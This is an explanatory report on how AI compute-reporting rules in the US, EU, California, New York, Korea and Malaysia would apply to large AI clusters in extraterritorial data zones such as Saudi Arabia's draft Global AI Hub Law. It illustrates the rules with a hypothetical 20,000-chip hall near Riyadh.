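# Reporting large AI clusters and training runs located in extraterritorial data zones

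## What a data zone is, and what compute reporting measures

A data zone is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, on the territory of one state (the host state) where the law of another (the guest state) governs some or all of the activity inside. Governments first used the arrangement to keep copies of public records safe abroad, which is why it is commonly called a "data embassy". Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates now want to apply it to the much larger sites where companies and governments run AI systems. Compute reporting is a newer practice in which a company must tell a government that it holds a very large cluster of AI chips or has used a very large amount of computation to train a model.

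Suppose an Indian company installs 20,000 American-designed AI chips in a closed-off hall of a data centre near Riyadh, and a treaty between India and Saudi Arabia puts the hall under Indian law. The case is invented, though a Saudi draft law provides for arrangements much like it. The company trains a model in the hall and sells access to it in Europe. India, whose law applies in the hall, might want a report on the cluster. So might Saudi Arabia, which supplies the land and electricity, the United States, which controls exports of the chips, and the European Union, which regulates the market where access is sold. Whether any of them gets a report depends on what triggers the duty to report under its rules: the company's nationality, the site, the chips or the sale.

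### From Estonia's archives to the Saudi draft law

The first data embassy is Estonia's, located in Luxembourg. The two countries' prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017, and its text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve it. Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, where Estonia installs its own equipment. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without the consent of Estonia's representative, although the agreement presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the stored data count as Estonian state archives.

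The word "embassy" overstates the centre's legal status. Luxembourg's government wrote in its explanatory note to the bill that the centre is not legally an embassy, that the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, and that the agreement gives no immunity to any person. No article puts the premises under Estonian law. Article 8 places the agreement under international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data centre in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another, and treats the 2017 agreement as the first example, although the agreement's text does not give Estonia that much legal authority.

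Estonia obtained immunity, which keeps the host's officers out. Choosing the governing law is a further step, because it settles which statutes, including any reporting duty, bind the people and companies inside. The distinction made little difference in Luxembourg, where Estonia was storing its own records on its own machines. GovInsider reported that Estonia would keep ten priority databases there, including the treasury's information system and the business register, and that the location of the servers would stay secret. The transfer was still under way in June 2019, according to Euronews (2019), and the holdings ran to terabytes. Storing data on that scale needs hardly any of the computing power that reporting rules are concerned with.

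Monaco also has a data embassy in Luxembourg, but few other states have taken up the idea. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), Bahrain instead passed a domestic law that allows foreign law to apply to designated cloud environments, subject to case-by-case approval, without first requiring a treaty between two governments. The paper also notes that newer versions of these sites cover computing as well as storage, and gives Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft as its two examples.

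Saudi Arabia's finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced at Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was preparing rules for data embassies. On 14 April 2025 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which regulates cloud computing and data centres, published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment until 14 May. The draft has little to do with AI as such. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) points out that the term appears only in the title, and that the text refers to "advanced technologies" instead.

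### The three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law calls a zone a "hub" and sets out three kinds. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub is either a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically isolated section of one with clear boundaries. A hub can therefore be a single hall, with ordinary Saudi law governing the rest of the building.

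| | Operator | User | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private Hub** | The guest state's government | That government alone | The guest state's law, under a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| **Extended Hub** | An operator with Saudi approval, under agreements that also involve its guest state | The operator itself or its subscribers | The guest state's law |
| **Virtual Hub** | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia, with Saudi approval | The provider's customers | The law of the foreign state where the customer has its domicile or incorporation |

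For a Virtual Hub, the draft replaces "Guest Country" with "Designated Foreign State". Saudi Arabia can approve such a state without signing a bilateral agreement with it, so Virtual Hubs would be the easiest kind of hub to set up in large numbers.

The Indian company in the example would want an Extended Hub. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, India would then have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with international practice on data protection and cybersecurity. That would give India a reason to know what the operator is doing, but nothing in the lawyers' accounts obliges it to ask how many chips the hall contains. Lawyers also differ on whom an Extended Hub serves. Clyde & Co describe an operator hosting for itself or its own subscribers. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, a note for the firm Bird & Bird, describes a hub that hosts data for the guest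 state under an approved operator's management. If O'Connell is right, a private company training a commercial model might not qualify. The World Economic Forum's paper and the CMS note both support Clyde & Co's reading, which makes it the more likely one.

The privilege is also limited to the hub. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), an article-by-article summary, operators remain subject to Saudi law for what they do outside the Extended Hub unless they have a specific exemption. If the Indian company rented a second hall in the same building but outside the hub, without an exemption, it would be subject to Saudi law there and to a different legal system in its first hall.

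It is harder to tell what the foreign law governs in a Virtual Hub. Pinsent Masons say it governs "customer content", meaning the software, applications, data, text, audio, video or images that a customer or its end users store. That would seem to include a trained model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, but not the chips, which belong to the Saudi provider. Al Tamimi & Company likewise put the data under foreign law, whereas Clyde & Co write that the provider itself must comply with the foreign state's laws. If the narrower reading is right, a foreign rule about models could apply in a Virtual Hub, but a foreign rule about clusters would have nothing to apply to. The final text would have to settle this.

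The draft contains one thing that resembles reporting. According to O'Connell, the "Competent Authority", a Saudi body that the government has yet to name, would keep a register of all hubs with their foreign states and agreements. He mentions no entry for the number or speed of the chips. A register without those details would show that the hall near Riyadh exists and which law applies in it, but would not distinguish a file server from a training cluster. Saudi authorities would also control the register and have the power to end the arrangement on national-security grounds.

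### Where the plans stand in 2026

The draft Hub Law had not become law by May 2026, according to CMS's expert guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and the World Economic Forum's paper of the same month still called it a draft. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) listed nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, including draft cybersecurity guidelines, but not the Hub Law. A consultancy's list can easily leave out a draft from the year before, so the omission proves little either way. Anyone relying on the draft should first check Umm al-Qura, the Saudi official gazette.

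In January 2026, G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, launched a commercial framework it calls Digital Embassies. Governments would sign agreements with each other that settle in advance whose law governs the data and systems. A second product, Greenshield, then enforces those terms by controlling who has access, how the machines handle data and what auditors can see. G42 says its infrastructure arm, Core42, already runs sovereign clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE. The offer goes further than the Saudi draft, in which a hub has a fixed location, because G42 designed Greenshield to keep the same legal controls in place as work moves between sites. A report that named one site could therefore soon be out of date.

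G42 is pitching digital embassies to foreign governments as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries with expensive energy and land, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). The launch announcement mentions discussions with partner countries but names none that has signed. India may be one candidate, because Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI* reported that data embassies came up in talks in Delhi during a visit by the UAE's president. G42 says the framework complements the 5-gigawatt AI campus under development in the UAE, but does not say that any part of the campus would be an embassy.

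Gulf News' *Kingdom aims to attract AI firms* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's communications minister, Abdullah Al Swaha, told a Silicon Valley forum in September 2026 that the kingdom was working with the private sector to develop more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) calls this a plan, and the capacity of existing sites supports that more cautious word. *السعودية ترسخ مكانتها عالمياً في الذكاء الاصطناعي بنمو مراكز البيانات وتسارع التصنيع الذكي*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, puts operating capacity at just over 440 megawatts in 2025, up from 68 in 2021. The 14 gigawatts would be about 32 times as much. None of it is known to be in a hub, and no hub can exist under the draft law until it takes effect, although a separate treaty like Luxembourg's would presumably not have to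 wait.

Gigawatts measure electrical power, so they give only a rough idea of computing power. Computer Weekly reported a Saudi plan to install "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips with a demand of 500 megawatts. If that means 300,000 chips, each accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts, and the hall with 20,000 chips would need about 33 megawatts. Fourteen gigawatts would then power about 420 such halls. The true number could be much higher or lower, since some of the capacity will go to ordinary cloud services and newer chips will draw different amounts of power.

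According to the same article, political analysts and people in the industry expected the draft law to help Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips whose export the United States restricted, which would help explain why the kingdom wants hubs. The reasoning is that Washington would worry less about chips in a facility governed by a friendly state's law. That prediction may be right, but it depends on American licensing officials, whom a Saudi law cannot bind.

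### FLOP, FLOP/s and clusters

Reporting rules usually measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. FLOP measures an amount of work, like the distance a lorry has driven, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed.

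A cluster is a group of chips with network links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Its capacity is the sum of the chips' speeds. Assume that each of the 20,000 chips near Riyadh can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is in the range of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The cluster's capacity is then:

20,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Chips rarely reach their full speed in training because they wait for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of capacity, the hall performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it uses roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ten-day run on the same equipment uses 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a ninth as much.

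A reporting rule can use either quantity. A cluster-capacity threshold is set in FLOP/s, and a company must report any cluster above that speed, even if the machines stand idle. A training-compute threshold is set in FLOP, and a company must report when it has used more than that amount of computation for training. The same cluster can therefore fall below the capacity threshold while a training run on it exceeds the compute threshold. In 2023 the United States set general thresholds of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters and 10²⁶ FLOP for training, both since rescinded. The cluster near Riyadh would have fallen below the first, but its ninety-day run would have exceeded the second.

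### Why governments have wanted reports

Computation is a crude measure of what an AI model can do, but officials use it partly because they can count it. The chips come from very few suppliers. According to the World Economic Forum's paper, Nvidia dominates the design of AI processors and one Taiwanese company makes more than 90 per cent of the advanced ones. A training site may need 200 acres or more and a continuous supply of electricity. A government can ask who has bought the chips and where they are, even if it cannot yet tell what a model will be able to do.

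The location of large training capacity matters to a government, which may want to protect the sites against theft or sabotage, or to judge how much capacity a rival could use. A data zone works against the purpose of reporting because some guests want secrecy. Estonia's refusal to disclose where its servers are made sense for a backup of the population's records, but refusing to disclose the location of a 20,000-chip cluster would withhold information the report is meant to provide.

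It can be hard to tell who holds the capacity, even in an ordinary data centre. One company may own the building and another the chips, while a third rents the chips by the hour and trains the model. A data zone also involves a state. In a Private Hub that state is the operator, so the operator is unlikely to be covered by another government's questionnaire.

The remaining purpose of reporting is to let officials ask about a model's abilities and safeguards before many people are using it. Notice of a large training run gives them that chance, but a capacity report can't, because the same cluster might be training a new model or only answering customers' questions with an old one. A report on a training run, however, gives no warning of capacity that nobody has used yet. It also may not show where the model is later. The chips near Riyadh are hard to move, but the finished model is a file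 that the company could copy to a server in another country in an afternoon.

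## The US reporting triggers of 2023 and 2024, and their rescission

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on large models and clusters under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information on whether American industry can supply the national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording still matters to anyone drafting a new rule, because small differences between the order and the regulation that BIS later proposed would change which sites and companies have to report.

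### Section 4.2 of the order

Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), imposed two duties. The first applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The definition also required that they perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

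These companies had to keep the government informed about the training they were doing or planning, including its physical and cyber protections; who owned and held the model's weights; and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or behave dangerously.

The second duty applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company with such a cluster would have had to report it even if the company trained no models of its own. The order did not require anyone to state which country's law governed the site, so the owner of a cluster in a data zone near Riyadh could have complied by reporting only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

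A company cannot know before training whether a model will be dangerous, which is why the order refers to "potential" dual-use models and clusters. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. The order set interim thresholds to apply until the Secretary did so.

The interim threshold for training was more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Because both kinds counted, a developer could not stay below the threshold by switching from floating-point to whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The hypothetical hall of 20,000 chips near Riyadh, running at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would reach 10²³ in about 83 minutes and 10²⁶ in about 58 days.

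The interim definition of a cluster had three conditions:

- The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second had to connect them "transitively". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.
- Together they had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, which is the peak speed of the hardware, whatever speed it reaches in practice. At the speed assumed for the chips near Riyadh, 40,000 of them would be enough.

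The order's long list of definitions does not include "datacenter". A single building plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a campus of six buildings with one owner and one power supply would count as one data centre or six. The answer could determine whether the owner had to report anything.

Section 4.2(c) relied on the President's emergency powers over malicious cyber activity instead of the Defense Production Act. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have had to bar foreign resellers from offering their service unless the resellers passed on the same information. Section 4.2(d) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign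 account holders. Neither provision set a condition on the country where a provider's machines were located.

The interim test in section 4.2(c) was narrower than the one for developers, however, because the run had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also take place on a cluster that met the co-location, networking and speed conditions. If the Indian company had rented its 20,000 chips from an American cloud provider, its 90-day run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations would have exceeded the operations threshold. But the hall's capacity of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would have been too low to meet the speed condition, so the provider would not have had to report the run. The same run on twice as many chips, finished in half the time, would have been reportable.

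### What companies filed in early 2024

Commerce acted two days before its deadline. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the proposed rule it later published in the Federal Register (2024). It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The survey therefore probably missed companies that owned a large cluster but built no models, although the order's second duty covered them.

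Very little about the answers is public. BIS's proposal includes neither the responses nor the number of companies that responded, and the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The closest public figure is BIS's September 2024 estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The figure is an estimate of how many companies would have to report, not a count of filings. The range is surprisingly wide, given that BIS had already surveyed the industry.

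BIS added that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. If so, the companies surveyed in January must have described mostly plans, smaller models and security arrangements, and few finished models above 10²⁶ operations.

### The BIS proposal of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the one-off survey into a regular duty, in a new section 702.7 of its regulations on industrial surveys. A "covered U.S. person" would have to email BIS each quarter if it was engaged in either of two "applicable activities" or planned to be within six months. One was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

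The notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would reply to each notice with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for each of the next seven quarters, after which it could stop filing until it had a new activity.

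The six-month forecast would give BIS early warning of most projects, since companies rarely plan a large training run in a few weeks. But if a company decided late, BIS might not hear of the run until it was well under way. If a company with a cluster already running decided on 20 April to start a 90-day run on 1 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July, 75 days into the run. BIS could then ask questions, but the company would have 30 days to answer, until mid-August, two weeks after the run had finished.

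The proposed rule would have required BIS to ask about training activities, the ownership and protection of weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not mention a cluster's location or capacity. BIS could have asked about other topics, and it presumably meant to collect both facts, since its explanation of the proposal repeats the order's requirement to report them. But the rule itself would not have guaranteed that officials learned where a cluster was.

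The proposal would also have given BIS less information about existing clusters. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, whereas the proposal covered "coming into possession" of one. The narrower wording may have been a drafting error, because BIS wrote elsewhere in the document that companies which had already developed large clusters would have to file. Under the literal wording, though, a company could report a new cluster once, confirm seven times that nothing had changed, and then stop reporting it while it was still running.

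### Who counted as a "covered U.S. person"

The order set no nationality test for cluster owners, but BIS added one. Its definition of a covered U.S. person includes American citizens and lawful permanent residents, any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it "(including foreign branches)", and "any person (individual) located in the United States".

The legal basis of the proposal helps explain the choice. BIS relied on its power under the Defense Production Act to study the American industrial base, and wrote that it needed to know how many US companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so. A cluster that an Indian company owns in Saudi Arabia is not part of American industry in any ordinary sense, however important it is to national security.

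The words about foreign branches matter most for a data zone. A branch is part of the same legal person as its parent company, so an American company that ran a cluster through its Saudi branch would have had to report it, even if the cluster stood in a hub under another country's law. A subsidiary is a separate company, so a Saudi-incorporated subsidiary that owned the same chips would have fallen outside the definition. BIS could have argued that the American parent was still "developing" the cluster through its subsidiary, but the proposal has no rule on ownership or control to settle the point.

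The definition also has a gap inside the United States. A foreign company that operated a cluster in Virginia without forming an American entity would not be organised under US law, and the clause on location covers only individuals. An American engineer employed by the Indian company near Riyadh, by contrast, would be a covered person as a citizen, though it is doubtful that such an engineer "conducts" the company's training run. BIS's estimate of at most 15 companies suggests that it did not intend to collect quarterly reports from individual employees.

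Every notice under the proposal would have come from the company that owned or used the compute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that BIS add a voluntary channel for reports from company staff and third parties. In a data zone, that might have let a landlord or an engineer tell BIS about a cluster that the owner had left out of its notice.

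### The two texts compared

| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(a) and (b), 2023 | BIS proposal, section 702.7, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Companies developing or intending to develop potential dual-use models; anyone with a large cluster | Covered U.S. persons, including foreign branches of US entities |
| **Training trigger** | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations |
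| **Biological data** | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster speed** | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| **Networking** | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| **Place** | "Physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition |
| **Timing** | "On an ongoing basis" for models; no interval for clusters | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months |
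| **Cluster details** | Existence, location and total capacity | Notice of the activity, then answers to BIS's questions |

The change in the networking figure would have exempted some clusters from reporting. A site with enough chips and 200 Gbit/s links met the order's definition but would not have met BIS's. BIS gave no reason for choosing 300 Gbit/s. The most likely reason is that the machines used for the largest training runs already had faster links, so the higher figure would exclude ordinary data centres while still covering the clusters officials cared about.

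BIS also left out the reference to a single data centre, and this omission would have made it easier to count linked sites as one cluster. It did not explain this change either, so it is unclear whether the agency was thinking of distributed training or thought the networking condition was enough.

The order and the proposal set almost the same threshold for training, but the order counted all the computation used to train a model, while the proposal counted the computation in a training run. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, pauses for a month, and then trains the same model with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the company could argue that it had conducted two runs, each below 10²⁶. The proposal's text would also let an official treat the two stages as one run, because BIS defined a training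 run broadly as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including both initial training and later fine-tuning.

BIS specified how to count operations. A multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, counts as two operations. Counting it as one would halve a developer's total. The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations in which the hardware can skip zeros. The order had neither rule, so two companies with identical machines could in good faith have reported different capacities.

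### The revocation and the unfinished rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, marks the 2023 order as defunct.

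The revocation removed the interim thresholds and the instruction to collect reports, but it left in place the Defense Production Act, which is the source of the power to demand them. BIS had cited the order as one of three authorities for its proposal, along with the Act and an earlier order delegating the President's powers under it. A future administration could therefore bring back compute reporting without going to Congress, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering power in force.

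The proposed rule was still on the BIS agenda several months after the order was revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, published in September 2025, lists it under "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 edition. An agenda is only a list of plans, though, and this one seems to have carried over many entries from earlier years. A later edition gives less evidence that a final rule was coming. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of that edition, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the AI reporting rule among short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn actions. However, the firm was covering rules on international trade and could have left out a domestic survey.

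On this evidence, the reporting proposal is best described as dormant, because these sources contain no sign that BIS finalised it and no published notice of withdrawal. BIS has also been slow to formally remove a rule it had abandoned. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide controls on chip exports, but it formalised the rescission only on 19 November 2026, in an export-control rule on remote access to advanced chips described on BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* page. Readers can check the proposal's exact status in the federal regulatory agenda under RIN 0694-AJ55.

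### The dispute over compute thresholds

Both texts assume that the amount of computation is a useful indicator of a model's risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, objects that it is a poor one. A large model can be harmless, and a smaller one can be dangerous if its developers chose the right data or found a more efficient method. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, so over time a fixed threshold misses more of the models with the abilities that worried officials when they set it.

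The order's threshold for models trained on DNA or protein sequences is a thousand times lower than its general one, because such models may be dangerous at a much smaller size. Since officials accept that subject matter can change the threshold this much, it is fair to ask why they should apply a single threshold to all other models.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a developer must adopt. Regulators can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas they can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model. Compute is also easy to measure, and outsiders can check it to some extent against the number of chips and the length of the run.

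The American rules were close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Companies that exceeded the threshold had to file a notice and answer some questions, but they faced no ban and needed no licence. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company able to pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

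Reporting is a small burden, so developers of harmless models lose little when the threshold catches them. But dangerous models that fall below the threshold never reach the stage where officials would examine them more closely. The disagreement is therefore about how many such models there are, and no public data from the 2024 survey can help settle it. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also require more companies to report, and at some point the burden would no longer be small.

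Faster hardware causes the opposite problem, because a threshold meant for at most 15 companies would cover more every year unless officials raised it. In 2024 BIS believed that almost no model in use had passed 10²⁶ operations, but 20,000 recent chips can now do that much work in two months. The order required regular updates to the thresholds for this reason, but the interim figures were still in place when President Trump revoked the order.

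The Center's objection has less force against cluster thresholds. An owner who reports 10²⁰ operations per second is describing equipment, and nobody has to infer from that figure how dangerous a particular model is. If the government wants to know where large training capacity is and who controls it, a cluster's speed and location are close to what it needs to measure. They don't show what the cluster is being used for, but the BIS proposal would have let officials ask.

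## Reporting duties in force at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no state appears to have a published rule that requires a report simply because a cluster's speed exceeds a figure in FLOP/s. The best-known threshold of that kind, 10²⁰ FLOP/s in the United States, ended when the 2023 order was revoked. A government can collect information without publishing a rule, as BIS did with its survey of January 2024 and could do again, so it is hard to be certain that no such duty exists.

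Officials can still learn of the cluster in other ways. Some laws apply once a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, regardless of which machines it used. Others apply to data centres above a certain size, and American export rules produce paperwork when advanced chips leave the United States or are transferred abroad. The table lists the duties most likely to reveal a large cluster or training run.

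| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 52** | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training | The model's provider | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold |
| **California SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | The developer | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Risk summaries and incidents; published safety documents |
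| **New York RAISE Act** (main duties from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | Incidents within 72 hours | Registration details and incidents; published safety documents |
| **Korea's AI Basic Act** | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | The AI company | Ministry of Science and ICT | After the company takes the required safety measures | Results of those measures |
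| **EU energy reporting** | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | The data centre's owner or operator | A European database | By 15 May each year | Location, power, energy, water, server capacity |
| **Saudi registration** | Providing data-centre services | The provider | Communications, Space and Technology Commission | On registering | The provider and its services |
| **US data-centre licence, § 744.24** | Access to more than 12 million TPP for companies from restricted countries | The exporter, or the data centre's owner or operator | BIS | Before the shipment or change of use | A licence application |
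| **US exporter reports, § 743.10** | Unlicensed chips for US-headquartered recipients in five countries | The exporter | BIS | Monthly | Details set by BIS |
| **Conditions on Gulf chip approvals** | The approvals of November 2025 | G42 and Humain | BIS | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Legislatures and agencies amend these rules often, so anyone preparing a filing should start from the current official text.

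### Training-compute duties

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds and the most direct filing requirement. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring it under the Act's strictest rules, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

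The hall of 20,000 chips near Riyadh would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under six days, and its 90-day run would use 16 times that amount. A company planning to sell the model in Europe would therefore know in advance that the run would cross the threshold, so the notice could fall due before training began. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission supports this reading by telling providers to estimate the total before they start a large training run.

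The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but the provider does not have to state where the chips are or how many it used. The provider must also keep technical documentation covering the computation, training time and energy consumed, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. An official could divide the computation by the training time to get an average speed. The machines' combined peak speed must have been at least that high, but these figures would not show where the machines are. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

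California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the law concerns published documents. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this size, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A developer that publishes a framework has therefore probably passed 10²⁶ operations or expects to, although a smaller company could publish one voluntarily.

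The law requires two kinds of filing with the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they give the office. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer could comply with both duties without disclosing the size or location of a training run.

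New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and, after amendments in 2026, closely resembles the Californian law. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, publish their safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so they are not yet in force at the end of 2026. Here too the filings concern the developer and its incidents, and would cover a cluster only if it were connected to an incident.

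South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks over the life of an AI system whose training passes a compute threshold, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely it affects people, so a large run alone does not trigger the duty. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry should learn from the filings which systems have passed the threshold, but the filings are about safety measures and could arrive long after the run.

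Of these filings, only the EU's notice is mainly about compute, and it does not include the chips' location. None of the four laws applies to a cluster that is idle or used only to answer users' questions.

### Facility duties

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. A hall like the one near Riyadh, at about 33 megawatts, is about 66 times that size and would be covered if it stood in an EU member state. Under a 2024 regulation that supplements the directive, the owner or operator must report each year to a European database. The report names the owner, operator and location, and gives the installed power, energy and water use, and several other indicators. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

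Server capacity is the indicator in the EU's facility rules that comes closest to measuring computing speed. It relies on benchmark scores for ordinary servers, so it is a poor guide to how fast a hall of AI chips can train a model. Power is a better clue, because few buildings other than AI sites draw tens of megawatts in one hall. But the Commission publishes only aggregated figures, so other governments and the public can't use the database to find a particular cluster.

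In Saudi Arabia, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which published the draft Hub Law, also registers companies that provide data-centre services. The register shows the commission who is in the market, but registration does not depend on how much computing power a site has. A company that rents a hall and fills it with its own chips may not count as a provider of data-centre services. In that case, the landlord would be registered and the Indian company in the example would not. The commission's current regulations specify who must register, so they are worth checking before planning a site.

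Malaysia may soon require something closer to a cluster report than any other host state does. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that the government wanted to collect information from companies planning data centres. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that applicants would have to provide the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) they bring into the country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators would also disclose their electricity use and name their largest cloud customers, and officials would monitor each site throughout its life, not only at approval.

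None of this is in force. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The minister has also narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to American export controls, so a cluster of Chinese chips of any size would stay outside it. Malaysia already controls the export, transit and transshipment of advanced American AI chips, but those rules cover chips that leave the country or pass through it. They seem to date from July 2025. The Straits Times gives July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's version of the same report, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026), puts them a year earlier, and the account of the minister's announcement also places them in 2025.

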